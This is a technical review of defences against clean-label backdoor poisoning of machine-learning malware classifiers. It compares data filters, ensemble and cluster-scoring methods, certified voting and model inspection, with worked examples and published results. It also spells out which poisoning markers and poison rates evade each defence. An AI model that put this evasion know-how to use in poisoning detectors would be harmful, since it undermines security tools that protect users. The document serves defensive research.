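NIST's 2025 vocabulary, written by Vassilev and colleagues, gives malware feeds as an example of where clean-label poisoning is realistic. For poisoning that lowers overall accuracy, it suggests cleaning the data and then protecting it with provenance and integrity attestation, meaning verifiable evidence of where the data came from and that nobody has changed it. It lists provenance again for poisoning aimed at particular files, but not for backdoors, where it covers filters, repairs, certified defences and the tracing method of Shan and colleagues. The omission may reflect what researchers had tested by then.

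The joint guidance from NSA and its partners recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. Each training run should begin with a check of the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the vendor should stop the run and audit the whole database. Organisations that buy data should consider asking suppliers to certify that it contains no known compromised material. But a supplier could honestly certify a feed full of poisoned files, because nobody would yet know they were poisoned.

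NSA and its partners acknowledge part of this limit, noting that subtle edits, such as hidden watermarks, are harder to defend against when they look valid to a human reviewer but affect what a model learns. Their advice on telling attacks from ordinary drift is less useful here, because a marker backdoor may cause no visible change in a model's performance. They suggest that slow changes probably come from drift and abrupt ones from an attacker. A vendor could follow all of this guidance, store every file exactly as it arrived and still train on the marker.

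## Filtering out unusual or tightly grouped files before training

A vendor that finds nothing odd in its provenance records can still search the feature vectors for signs of a marker and delete suspicious files before training. Severi and colleagues tried this in 2021 with three general-purpose filters: Isolation Forest, spectral signatures and HDBSCAN. Only the files labelled benign need filtering.

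### Isolation Forest

Isolation Forest measures how quickly random splits separate a file from the others. In its usual form it works like this:

1. Draw a random sample of 256 files.
2. Pick a feature at random and a random threshold between its lowest and highest values in the sample, and split the sample there.
3. Split each part again in the same way until every file is alone or the tree is eight levels deep.
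4. Build 100 such trees, run every training file down all of them, and average the number of splits, h, that it takes to isolate the file.

The score is 2^(−h/c), where h is the number of splits needed to isolate a file and c is the average expected for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 files. A file that needs the average number of splits scores 0.5, and one that needs only four splits scores 0.76. A common default is to flag every file that scores above 0.5.

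Suppose six programs import 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 60 libraries. A first threshold picked at random between 2 and 60 has a 93% chance (54/58) of landing between 6 and 60, which isolates the program with 60. Isolating the program with four libraries takes at least two splits, and usually at least three, because the first split tends to cut off only the program with 60.

The filter assumes that poisoned files have values that few other files have. Sampling keeps 6,000 poisoned files from hiding each other, even though no threshold on the marker's features can separate them from one another. If 2% of the benign files are poisoned, a sample of 256 contains about five of them, and a few splits are enough to separate a group that small from the rest.

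### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter for neural networks that classify images. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. A later layer of that network turns each example x into a list of numbers R(x), its learned representation. For each label, the defender then

1. computes the average representation, R̄, and subtracts it from each R(x);
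2. finds the direction v along which the results vary most, known as the top singular vector;
3. gives each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²;
4. removes the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected.

The defender then trains a new network on the rest.

In a small example, ten files are each represented by two numbers. Eight are clean, with two each at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two are poisoned, both at (10, 0). The average is (2, 0), and the files vary most in the first number. The poisoned files each score 64, and the clean ones score between 1 and 9. The defender expects two poisoned files and removes the three highest-scoring files, which are the two poisoned ones and one clean one.

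The method assumes that the poisoned files pull away from the rest in one shared direction. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a paper on unlearning backdoors, explains why they might: as a network learns to use the marker, the representations of poisoned examples become more like one another than like those of clean examples with the same label. Tran and colleagues also worked out how far apart the two groups must be. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of a class, and neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the scores separate the groups almost completely when

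(distance between the two averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

When 2% of the files are poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 17σ apart. For 30 poisoned files among 300,000 benign ones, the required distance is 245σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. It still shows why small attacks are harder to detect this way.

The filter worked well on images, often removing every poisoned example, but those attacks used false labels, which make a network rely more heavily on the marker. When *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on correctly labelled poison, the filter found no poisoned images in most experiments, even though it could flag 135 images and only 100 were poisoned. The researchers had also restricted the filter to the poisoned class, which a real defender of an image classifier wouldn't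 know.

### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN groups files by density. For each file, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, which is large where files are sparse. It then raises the distance between any two files to the larger of their two neighbour distances, unless it is already greater. Using these adjusted distances, it links all the files by the shortest available connections and cuts the links from longest to shortest. Groups that are large enough and stay together over many cuts become clusters, and the remaining files count as noise.

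Severi and colleagues set k to 600 and the smallest cluster size to 3,000, or 1% of the benign files. HDBSCAN only forms the clusters, so they needed a rule for deleting files. They used the silhouette score, which compares a file's average distance to its own cluster, a, with its average distance to the nearest other cluster, b:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Suppose one cluster has files at 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 on a single feature, and another has files at 6, 8 and 10. The file at 1.1 is on average 0.1 away from the other files in its cluster (a) and 6.9 away from the files in the other cluster (b), so its score is 0.99. The file at 8 has a = 2 and b = 6.9, so its score is 0.71. Severi and colleagues assumed that files sharing a marker would form an unusually tight cluster, so they deleted files from each cluster with a probability that depended on the cluster's score.

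The minimum cluster size limits what this method can find. Fewer than 3,000 poisoned files can't form a separate cluster at these settings. A lower minimum would allow smaller poisoned clusters, but also many more natural ones.

### What the filters removed in 2021

Severi and colleagues planted 6,000 poisoned files in EMBER's training set, 1% of the total, with markers limited to the 17 features that an attacker can set in working programs. They kept the 32 most important features, ran each filter and retrained the classifier on the remaining files. They used Isolation Forest with its default settings, and the spectral filter removed the files with the highest 15% of scores.

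| Classifier and marker values | Filter | Poisoned files removed | Benign files removed | Poisoned share of removals | Accuracy on marked malware, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, rare | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 11,184 | 35% | 59.4% → 99.2% |
| LightGBM, rare | Spectral signatures | 962 | 45,000 | 2.1% | 59.4% → 71.2% |
| LightGBM, rare | HDBSCAN | 3,825 | 102,251 | 3.6% | 59.4% → 74.2% |
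| LightGBM, familiar | Isolation Forest | 204 | 8,927 | 2.2% | 83.2% → 83.7% |
| LightGBM, familiar | Spectral signatures | 328 | 45,000 | 0.7% | 83.2% → 79.3% |
| LightGBM, familiar | HDBSCAN | 1,607 | 115,282 | 1.4% | 83.2% → 84.3% |
| Neural network, rare | Isolation Forest | 6,000 | 14,512 | 29% | 41.0% → 100.0% |
| Neural network, rare | Spectral signatures | 906 | 45,000 | 2.0% | 41.0% → 64.1% |
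| Neural network, rare | HDBSCAN | 3,075 | 137,597 | 2.2% | 41.0% → 35.1% |
| Neural network, familiar | Isolation Forest | 175 | 13,289 | 1.3% | 84.6% → 80.3% |
| Neural network, familiar | Spectral signatures | 904 | 45,000 | 2.0% | 84.6% → 96.9% |
| Neural network, familiar | HDBSCAN | 1,610 | 120,401 | 1.3% | 84.6% → 89.5% |

If a filter deleted benign files at random, about 2% of the files it removed would be poisoned, because 2% of all the benign files are poisoned. That is the baseline for judging the poisoned share of a filter's removals.

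Isolation Forest caught every poisoned file when the marker used rare values, and the retrained LightGBM model detected 99.2% of marked malware. The filter also caught every poisoned file with a third marker, which used values that had little influence on the verdict in either direction. When the marker used familiar values, the filter did about as well as random deletion. It removed 9,131 files, of which 204 were poisoned, and deleting that many at random would have removed about 183 poisoned files. Real programs already share the marker's values, so random splits take as long to isolate a poisoned file as an ordinary one.

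The same filter found only about 1% of the poisoned files when it ran on all 2,351 features, because its random splits rarely used the marker's 17 features. Each split had a 0.7% chance of using one of them, so a path of eight splits had roughly a 6% chance of using any. If all 17 were among the 32 features kept, nearly every path of that length would use at least one.

The spectral filter did about as well as random deletion on EMBER. A random 15% of the benign files would contain about 900 poisoned ones. The filter found between 904 and 962 in three of the four runs in the table, and only 328 in the fourth. The version that Shan and colleagues adapted for EMBER also performed close to chance. The filter probably failed in the 2021 test because Severi and colleagues applied it to 32 raw features instead of a learned representation. Tran and colleagues had already found the signal too weak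 in raw images. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues also attributed the failure to working outside the model's own representation.

The published counts of benign files removed may include poisoned files throughout the column. Isolation Forest's count stays at 45,000, exactly 15% of 300,000, however many poisoned files it caught. If the counts do include poisoned files, 54% of Isolation Forest's removals in the first row were poisoned, instead of 35%.

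HDBSCAN found more than half of the poisoned files with rare values but also deleted between a third and a half of all benign files, because ordinary software forms dense groups too. When the poisoned files used familiar values, it did worse than removing files at random. In the LightGBM run, it removed 27% of the poisoned files and 39% of the clean ones, so the poisoned share of the remaining benign files rose from 2% to 2.4%.

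In the run with rare values on the neural network, filtering with HDBSCAN made the classifier more vulnerable, lowering its accuracy on marked malware from 41.0% to 35.1%. Severi and colleagues don't explain this, but their main experiments suggest a reason. With a 16-feature marker of rare values, the same network detected 33.5% of marked malware when 6,000 files were poisoned and 18.9% when 3,000 were. HDBSCAN left 2,925 poisoned files, so it may have brought the attack closer to its most effective size.

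Accuracy also fell by about four points in two runs with familiar values, one using the spectral filter and the other Isolation Forest. Some increases are just as hard to explain. For example, the spectral filter raised the network's accuracy from 84.6% to 96.9% even though it removed poisoned files at the rate expected by chance. The study gives one figure for each combination and no measure of spread, so differences of this size may partly reflect variation between training runs.

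Filters also struggle with smaller attacks. Tian and colleagues poisoned 30 files in EMBER and 100 in Drebin, which brought accuracy on marked malware below 0.05% on both. Neither Isolation Forest nor activation clustering, which groups files by a neural network's internal activity, gave useful protection. Tian and colleagues suspect that most of the defences they tried fail because they were designed for other data, such as images, whose pixel values all lie within a fixed range.

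### Grouping files by the reasons for their verdicts

Isolation Forest and HDBSCAN compare files by their feature values, whether or not those values affect the verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Make Data Reliable*, a paper for the security conference ACSAC, proposed comparing the explanations instead. If the classifier has learned the marker, the same few values should push every poisoned file towards benign. The method has six steps:

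1. Drop features that hardly vary.
2. Train a substitute model on the suspect data and use SHAP to find, for each file, the feature-value pairs that push its verdict strongly towards benign.
3. Count how many of these pairs each two files have in common, and connect the files in a network whose links are stronger when the count is higher.
4. Divide the network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which looks for groups with strong links inside and weak links outside.
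5. For each community, put its common pairs into the vectors of known malware and see how the model classifies them. The community whose pairs make malware look most benign is the suspect.
6. Search that community for the combination of pairs most likely to be the marker, and delete every file that contains it.

In step 3, a file with the pairs (f1 = 3, f2 = 7, f5 = 0) and another with (f1 = 3, f2 = 7, f8 = 1) have a count of two. Step 6 gives each combination a score:

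score = occurrences inside the suspect community / occurrences outside it

Suppose f1 = 3 occurs 6,000 times inside the community and 40,000 times outside, for a score of 0.15. If the combination of f1 = 3 and f2 = 7 occurs 5,900 times inside and 50 times outside, it scores 118. A combination can therefore score high even if each of its values is common, so the method may detect markers built from common values.

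According to the abstract of *Make Data Reliable*, the method removed more than 99.0% of the poisoned files with a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate refers to clean benign files, the method would wrongly remove fewer than about 300 of the 294,000 in the 2021 experiment. Isolation Forest deleted 8,927 of them and still missed nearly all the poison. Wang and colleagues also varied the substitute model and the vendor's final classifier, and concluded that the method doesn't depend on a specific model.

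Unlike the general filters, it also identifies the marker. A vendor can then search its malware collection for the same combination, check who submitted the matching files, and test whether the retrained classifier now detects marked malware.

These are the best published numbers for any method in this section, but they come from a narrow set of attacks. The code page for *Make Data Reliable* lists two of the 2021 marker strategies, tested on EMBER and the small Contagio PDF collection. Tian and colleagues' sparse-value markers came later, as did the 2026 compromise markers and malware-like files that Utomo and colleagues tested. Sparse markers are less effective on tree models, so a vendor that ships a neural network but uses a tree model as the substitute could miss them.

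Several steps could also fail in ordinary use. The method always ranks some community as the most suspicious, even in clean data, and that community may consist of installers from one toolkit. The code includes a run without an attack, and a vendor should do a similar run on data it trusts and count the deletions. The final step removes every file with the marker, including real programs that match it by chance. If 1,000 real programs match a marker of familiar values, the method deletes 0.3% of the clean benign files. Step 3 depends on exact matches, so it would work less well if the attacker varied the values slightly. It also takes much more computation on large datasets. EMBER's 300,000 benign files form 45 billion pairs, and 5 million files would form about 12.5 trillion, so a vendor would have to work on samples or compare only files that have something in common.

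### Choosing features and a removal threshold

Keeping too many features hides the marker among irrelevant values, while keeping too few may drop it altogether. Severi and colleagues (2021) kept 32 features. The vendor should rank features using a model trained on the suspect data, because a ranking from clean data may leave out the features of a rare-value marker. The vendor could also add the top features from an older model, in case the new ranking misses some.

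HDBSCAN and spectral signatures work with distances and variances, so a file size in the millions can outweigh a count between 0 and 20. A vendor should put the features on comparable scales before running either filter. Isolation Forest doesn't need this because it draws each threshold from the range of a single feature.

The removal threshold is harder to set because the vendor doesn't know how many files are poisoned, if any. The rule from Tran and colleagues removes 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned files. If 6,000 files were poisoned, a defender who expected that number would remove 9,000, a fifth of what the 15% threshold removed. But a defender who expected 3,000 would remove 4,500 and leave 1,500 poisoned files even if the ranking were perfect. In the unrestricted 2021 attack with 16 features, 1,500 poisoned files reduced LightGBM's accuracy on marked malware to 2.5%.

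A generous threshold removes clean files even when nobody is attacking. In its most successful run on LightGBM, Isolation Forest deleted about 3.8% of the clean benign files. At that rate, a vendor with 5 million benign files and no poison would lose about 190,000 of them.

### Losing rare but legitimate software

Those losses fall more heavily on unusual files, which may come from an uncommon compiler, a small developer or a company that writes its own programs. A classifier trained on less of this software is more likely to label similar programs as malware. Severi and colleagues warned in 2024 that discarding whole clusters may harm a model's performance on uncommon files in particular. Their 2021 results don't include false positive rates after filtering, so they don't show how large the effect is.

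A vendor can estimate the damage from filtering by training a classifier without the removed files and running it on them. If it labels many of these files as malware, customers with similar software will probably see false alarms. The classifier may also mislabel poisoned files if the attacker chose benign programs that resemble malware, so the vendor should check where the files came from before putting any back.

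Holding suspicious files back for review is therefore safer than deleting them, but 190,000 files are too many to review by hand. The vendor could automatically restore files from verified publishers and send the rest to further tests, such as the iterative scoring of clusters that Severi and colleagues proposed in 2024. Merging rare feature values, as Tian and colleagues did, avoids the choice by keeping every file, but it causes more false alarms.

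## Training extra models to find suspicious groups of files

A vendor with enough computing time can train extra models on parts of the suspect data and compare how they classify the rest. If a benign file is classified correctly only by models that have learned the marker, the file is worth investigating. Nested training and iterative cluster scoring use this idea to clean the training set. Partition defences instead keep the training set unchanged and have many separately trained models vote on each new file.

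### Nested training

Nested training looks for training files that divide an ensemble, a collection of models trained for the same task. *PBP* (2024), a paper on repairing backdoored malware classifiers, describes such disagreement as the main basis of current defences. Chadha, in *Trusted AI in the Cyber Domain*, a research poster, outlines what the vendor does with the ensemble:

1. Rank the training files by how much the models disagree about them.
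2. Add the ranked files to a new training set in stages.
3. After each stage, train a new model and monitor its performance.

Izmailov, Venkatesan and colleagues (2022) trained each model on a different subset of the data and used the models' disagreement about each file to decide whether to keep or remove it. They reported only a very small loss of performance. If the most disputed files come last, the vendor can stop before it reaches them.

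In an invented example, 20 models classify three benign files. All 20 classify an accounting program as benign. A poisoned remote-administration tool gets 12 votes for benign and eight for malware, and an unmarked tool of the same kind gets 11 for benign and nine for malware. A vendor that removes every file with five or more dissenting votes keeps the accounting program but loses both tools, although only one is poisoned.

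*Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work showing that outputs vary more for poisoned files than for legitimate ones across a set of modified models. Changing the file instead of the model has a similar effect, because some changes damage the marker, which may flip the verdict.

The disagreement between models is easy to see for marked malware, which looks malicious again once the marker stops working. But a poisoned training file really is benign, so if its ordinary features are typical of benign software, a model that doesn't rely on the marker will still classify it as benign, and there will be no disagreement. Nested training should work best when the poisoned programs resemble malware or when the marker looks suspicious to a model that hasn't learned it. Some of the 2021 markers looked suspicious to a clean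 neural network, but the familiar-value ones mostly didn't.

The models also have to differ in whether they learned the marker, and models trained on random subsets may not. Suppose each model trains on a random tenth of 600,000 files. If 6,000 are poisoned, every model receives about 600 of them, still 1% of its data, and the models may all learn the marker. If only 30 are poisoned, a model receives three on average, and about 4% of the models receive none. Subsets drawn by submitter or by month would differ more if the attacker's files came from a few accounts or arrived within a short period.

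Adding noise, meaning random changes to feature values, is another way to tell backdoored models from clean ones. Chadha explains that a backdoored model relies too heavily on the marker's features, so noise in the most important features raises its loss more than a clean model's. Ho, Reddy and colleagues used this sensitivity in a version of nested training for malware, described in *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems* (2022). In tests on two types of model trained on EMBER under a clean-label attack, it raised accuracy on marked malware from 3.42% to 93.2%.

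That is a large improvement, but a second result makes it harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues found that the marked malware often evaded classifiers trained without any poison, and nested training raised accuracy in that setting from 3.57% to the same 93.2%. The starting accuracy was almost the same in both tests, so the poisoned files did little to help this malware escape detection. The second test also had no poisoned files to remove, so at least part of the improvement must have come from something else. Perhaps the method removed ordinary benign files that resembled the marked malware, which would make the classifier stricter with similar files. A vendor that tries nested training should therefore check false positives on unusual benign software as carefully as it checks detection.

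The other drawback is computing time, and Severi and colleagues call nested training "high-cost". If training time is proportional to the number of files, training fifty models on half the data each takes as long as 25 normal runs. Adding the files back in ten equal stages takes another 5.5, for a total of about 30. A vendor that retrains small tree models once a month could probably do this, but one that retrains a large neural network every week might not be able to.

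### Iterative cluster scoring

Judging whole groups of files takes fewer models. In 2024, Severi and colleagues proposed clustering the benign data on a small set of features and then isolating the suspicious clusters step by step. The procedure resembles the variant that Baracaldo and colleagues left for future work, which starts with trusted data and adds one source at a time. Here, clusters take the place of sources, and the largest cluster takes the place of the trusted data. It works as follows:

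1. Train a decision tree on the data, rank the features by how much they help it separate the two classes, and keep only the top few.
2. Divide the benign files into clusters on those features with OPTICS, an algorithm that, like HDBSCAN, groups files by density and finds the number of clusters itself.
3. Take the largest cluster, add all the malicious files, and train a model on the result.
4. Calculate this model's average loss on each of the other clusters.
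5. Add the clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, train a new model, and score the remaining clusters again.
6. Repeat until the training set includes 80% of the clusters.
7. Discard or alter the rest, and train the final classifier.

The loss on a benign file with malware score p is −log(1 − p). A score of 0.02 gives a loss of 0.02, and a score of 0.75 gives a loss of 1.39. A low average loss therefore means that the model classifies most of the cluster as benign based on its training on other files.

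Training a new model for every cluster would take too long, so Severi and colleagues add 5% of the clusters in each round. Reaching 80% takes about 16 rounds, and each round trains a model on only part of the data. They consider this amount of training reasonable for decision trees and small neural networks.

### A worked example with five clusters

The losses in this table are invented. Cluster A is the largest and contains common desktop programs. Cluster B contains business software, cluster C contains installers from one toolkit, cluster D contains remote-administration tools, and cluster E contains the poisoned files. With so few clusters, the procedure adds one per round.

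| Cluster | Trained on A | A and B | A to C | A to D | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| D | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| E | 1.60 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 0.03 |

After the first round, B has the lowest loss of the four remaining clusters and joins A in the training set. C follows, then D. The training set now has four of the five clusters, or 80%, so the procedure stops and leaves out E. The last column shows what would have happened if the vendor had trained on E as well.

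D and E both start with high losses. The loss on D falls from 1.10 to 0.70 before any model trains on D, because remote-administration tools share ordinary features with business software and installers. The loss on E stays near 1.40 at first, because no other benign cluster has the marker and the files otherwise look suspicious. It drops to 0.03 as soon as a model trains on E.

The reason is the same as in the logistic regression example, where a benign file changes the marker's weight in proportion to its malware score. A loss of 1.40 corresponds to a score of about 0.75, so these files have a large effect on training, all through the same few features. Once the model learns that those features' values indicate a benign file, the scores of all the files in the cluster fall together. D has no such shared shortcut, so its loss falls less.

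A drop like this shows that one shared pattern explains the labels of a whole cluster. It doesn't show who put the pattern there, and a toolkit used mainly for suspicious-looking installers could produce the same drop. The vendor can look for other clusters that the model didn't train on but whose loss falls at the same moment, since they probably contain the pattern too. The vendor can also test the pattern on known malware, as the explanation-based filter does.

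The same effect can also make the method fail. If half the poisoned files were in B instead of E, the second model would learn the marker from B, the loss on E would drop early, and the procedure would add E as though it were clean.

### Results on network traffic

The fullest published results come from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Severi and colleagues presented at the IEEE Military Communications Conference in October 2025. That version covers a classifier of network traffic rather than files. The 2024 version also included malware tests, but at poison rates of up to 4%, so the 5% rate often quoted for the method applies only to network traffic.

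The traffic data comes from CTU-13, a public collection that includes recordings of the Neris botnet. Severi and colleagues divided the traffic into 30-second windows and described each window by about 1,100 features, such as the number of connections and the volume of data. The defence kept only four of these features. The table shows averages for a gradient-boosting model, which belongs to the same family of tree models as LightGBM. "Discard" means the defender deleted the leftover clusters, and "alter" means the defender overwrote their most important features. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of malicious traffic caught, and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

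| Poison rate | Attack success: no defence | Discard | Alter | F1: discard | F1: alter | False positives: discard | False positives: alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.70% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 85.93% | 90.61% | 0.21% | 0.08% |
| 0.5% | 85.80% | 6.45% | 10.95% | 94.84% | 93.19% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 88.45% | 0.15% | 9.75% | 95.43% | 93.37% | 0.04% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 85.75% | 0.00% | 9.30% | 87.13% | 92.64% | 0.18% | 0.05% |
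| 5% | 79.90% | 0.00% | 10.95% | 96.50% | 95.27% | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Severi and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in attack success of up to 90%. The largest drop in the table is 88.3 percentage points, at a 1% poison rate. The method worked about as well at 5% as at 0.1%, probably because it ranks clusters by loss and doesn't need an estimate of how many records are poisoned. Spectral signatures, tested on a neural network with the same traffic, did no better than random deletion.

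The neural network did much worse under the new defence too. After the defender discarded the leftover clusters, its F1 was 46% to 65% and its false positive rate was 0.83% to 1.62%. The defence also left 11% to 32% of the poisoned records in the training set, compared with less than 3% for gradient boosting. The paper's claim of high utility holds for the tree model but not for the network. A vendor that ships a neural network could use a tree model to find the suspicious clusters, but it would need to test the final network separately.

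Records with a less conspicuous marker, designed to preserve the normal relationships between traffic features, escaped removal more often. With gradient boosting, between 31% and 65% of these poisoned records stayed in the training set. Severi and colleagues expect little harm from this because the marker is weak. That argument is less reassuring for malware. Utomo and colleagues often reached attack success rates above 85% when they combined inconspicuous markers with malware-like files, but they didn't test nested training or iterative cluster scoring against those markers.

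### Discarding or altering the leftover clusters

Discarding a cluster removes its clean files along with any poisoned ones. The method sets aside a fifth of the clusters even when nobody has attacked, so a vendor with 700 clusters loses 140 at each retraining, and these tend to be the ones least like common software. The uneven F1 scores in the "discard" column may reflect which clean clusters were discarded.

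Altering keeps the records but replaces their most important features, including at least those used for clustering, with values drawn at random from the clean part of the data. This breaks up the marker and leaves hundreds or thousands of other features unchanged.

In the table, altering had a higher F1 score than discarding at only two of the five poison rates, although Severi and colleagues say it generally scores better. Its average F1 was still higher, at 93.0% compared with 92.0% for discarding, because it avoided the two worst results. Altering also gave fewer false positives at four of the five rates. However, attack success stayed at around 10% in most cases, possibly because some of the marker's features weren't among those replaced.

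Altering feature vectors may suit malware data less well. The values in a file's vector depend on one another, so random replacements can describe a program that couldn't exist. If a harmless program from an unusual compiler is flagged, altering its vector also removes the features that matter most, and the classifier learns less about similar software than it would from an unaltered file. A vendor that alters vectors should keep the originals in case a cluster turns out to be clean.

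It may be better to have analysts review the leftover clusters before choosing either option. Unlike 190,000 separate files, 140 clusters are few enough for analysts to check against the provenance records and decide which to restore.

### When the method would miss a marker

The procedure needs no trusted clean set, but it relies on the largest benign cluster being clean, and a marker made of familiar values may break that assumption. If the cluster contains enough poisoned files, the first model learns the marker, every marked cluster has a low loss, and the procedure adds them all without warning.

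A vendor can reduce the risk by starting from its own vetted programs, even if they cover only part of the benign software in the feed. If it has none, it could run the procedure again from the second-largest cluster and compare the leftovers. A cluster that one run accepts early and the other rejects is worth inspecting. There are no published results for either variation.

The marker must also involve the features the procedure keeps. Severi and colleagues accept that an attacker might avoid the most important features, but expect a marker without them to be harder to build and less effective. The sparse-value markers of Tian and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, so the vendor should rank the features with the same kind of model it ships, trained on the suspect data.

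Severi and colleagues discuss three other ways an attacker might get around the defence. They argue that aiming for the largest cluster would require accurate knowledge of the training data, that dividing the poisoned files among several markers would weaken each marker's effect, and that adding enough unusual data to move the poisoned clusters out of the worst fifth would attract attention. These arguments are reasonable, but Severi and colleagues don't test them. The argument about several markers also depends on how many files each marker needs, and Tian and colleagues needed only 30 for a neural network.

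### Guarantees from voting models

The methods so far all depend on poisoned files being recognisable in some way. A partition defence instead limits how much any one file can affect the result. The vendor divides the training files into separate groups, called partitions, trains one model on each, and classifies a new file by majority vote. *COLLIDER* (2022), a paper on training neural networks with backdoored data, lists this kind of voting among existing ways to make a model robust.

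Every training file belongs to exactly one partition, so a poisoned file can change at most one vote. For this to hold, a file's partition must depend only on the file itself. A vendor can ensure this by computing the partition from the file's hash, so that adding one file never moves another. If m models vote for malware and b for benign, the malware verdict survives r poisoned files as long as

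r < (m − b) / 2

Suppose 250 models vote 200 to 50. Each changed vote narrows the gap by two. After 74 changes the vote is 126 to 124 and the verdict is the same, but a 75th change would produce a tie. This is a certified defence because the guarantee follows from arithmetic and holds whatever the marker looks like and however much the attacker knows.

The same formula shows how far to trust a benign verdict. If 170 models vote benign and 80 vote malware, an attacker would have needed at least 45 poisoned files to cause the benign verdict. If the training data could contain that many, the vendor can't rule out that a backdoor caused it.

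The guarantees cover far fewer changes to the training data than attacks in this field make. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2021) tested the method on CIFAR-10. They split its 50,000 training images into 250 partitions, so each model learned from only 200. The verdict on half of the test images was guaranteed to survive nine changes to the training set, whereas the 2021 malware attack used 6,000 poisoned files.

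More partitions give a stronger guarantee but leave each model with less data. Suppose 90% of the models would detect a piece of marked malware if nobody had poisoned them. To survive r poisoned files, the vendor then needs more than 2.5 × r models. For a training set of 600,000 files, that works out as follows:

| Poisoned files to withstand | Models needed | Training files per model |
|---|---|---|
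| 30 | 76 | about 7,900 |
| 1,000 | 2,501 | about 240 |
| 6,000 | 15,001 | about 40 |

No model is likely to detect 90% of malware after training on 40 files, so a guarantee against 6,000 poisoned files isn't achievable at this scale. A guarantee against 30 looks much more realistic, and sampling and filters are most likely to miss attacks that small. A larger training set also helps if the number of poisoned files stays the same, because the vendor can add partitions without shrinking them.

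The calculation assumes the worst case, in which one poisoned file is enough to compromise a model. That will often be too pessimistic, although it happened in one of Tian and colleagues' tests. But if there are more poisoned files than the guarantee covers, partitioning may give little protection. If 6,000 poisoned files fall at random into 250 partitions of 2,400 files, each model gets about 24 of them, which is still 1% of its data, and every model may learn the marker.

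A vendor with good provenance records could assign partitions by submitter instead of by file. Each submitter would affect only one model, so the formula would count submitters instead of files. Three accounts with 2,000 poisoned files each could change at most three votes, but an attacker with 3,000 accounts could still reach every model. The partitions would also be uneven, and only one model would train on a given large publisher's software.

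Even random partitions have this problem with rare software. If the training data contains one copy of a company's custom program, only one of the 250 models learns from it, and the other 249 can outvote that model. Severi and colleagues make a related objection, that certified defences reduce a classifier's performance too much for security products, whose customers tolerate very few false alarms. They also note that the ensembles are often impractically large. A vendor would have to run all the models on every file it checks, which is difficult on a customer's machine but may be practical on the vendor's own servers for files already flagged as suspicious.

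## Checking and repairing a trained classifier

The filters, cluster scoring and voting models need the training files. A company that licenses a malware detector, or downloads one from a public repository, has only the finished classifier. *PBP* points out that data-retention or privacy rules can also leave a defender without the training files. These defenders can still test how the classifier responds to inputs they choose, and if it is a neural network, they can change its weights.

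### Searching for the marker

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, tries to reconstruct the marker from the model itself. For each class, it looks for the smallest change that makes the model put inputs from every other class into that one. The search minimises

(average loss on changed inputs, with the chosen class as the right answer) + λ × (size of the change)

The first term is low when the change works on nearly all inputs, and the second keeps the change small. The number λ sets the balance between them.

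A backdoor should make it unusually easy to move inputs into its target class. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, and a search looks for the smallest change that moves photographs into each class. The search has to change 40 to 60 pixels for nine of the classes, but only eight for the tenth. An outlier test flags the tenth class, and those eight pixels probably resemble the marker.

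A malware classifier has only two classes, so Neural Cleanse's search produces only two trigger sizes. Both are equally far from their midpoint, so an outlier test can't identify either as unusual. Severi and colleagues concluded in 2024 that Neural Cleanse needs more specific labels than "malicious" and "benign".

*Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted the search to an Android malware detector with yes-or-no features. On clean networks, the search had to add 21 features to make malware look benign, but only six or seven to make benign apps look malicious. In both directions, the changes worked more than 99% of the time. A defender who treated the smaller number as a sign of a backdoor would have flagged a clean model. They would also have suspected the wrong kind of backdoor, one that makes benign apps look malicious, whereas an attacker wants malware to look benign.

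A small change that flips verdicts therefore isn't proof of poisoning, since these networks had learned only from ordinary data.

### Comparing the model with known examples

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) does not try to find the marker. It trains a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to tell backdoored models from clean ones. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) introduced the method, which works as follows:

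1. Train many clean models on the same trusted data, each from a different random starting point.
2. Train many backdoored models, each with its own randomly drawn marker and attack settings. Together with the clean ones, these are the shadow models.
3. Send the same set of inputs, called queries, to every shadow model and record the answers.
4. Train the meta-classifier to predict from those answers whether a model has a backdoor.
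5. Send the queries to the suspect model and give its answers to the meta-classifier.

The defender can also adjust the queries while training the meta-classifier, so that clean and backdoored models are easier to tell apart. This is called query tuning.

The method classifies a model by its outputs, so it suits two-class malware detectors better than Neural Cleanse does. Yang and colleagues tested it on tree models trained on EMBER, creating the backdoors with the 2021 attack, 17 features and familiar values. They trained 2,304 clean and 2,304 backdoored shadow models on 2% of the clean training set, or about 12,000 files, and tested the meta-classifier on 128 clean and 128 backdoored models. Over five repetitions, the area under the ROC curve averaged 0.919 with query tuning and 0.800 without it.

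An area of 0.919 means that if one clean and one backdoored model are picked at random, the backdoored one gets the higher suspicion score about 92% of the time. That is good for a marker that the 2021 filters could barely find. But the poison rate was a high 4%, and Yang and colleagues didn't report how well MNTD detects the same attack at 1% or less. They also gave MNTD a list of the 35 features an attacker could modify.

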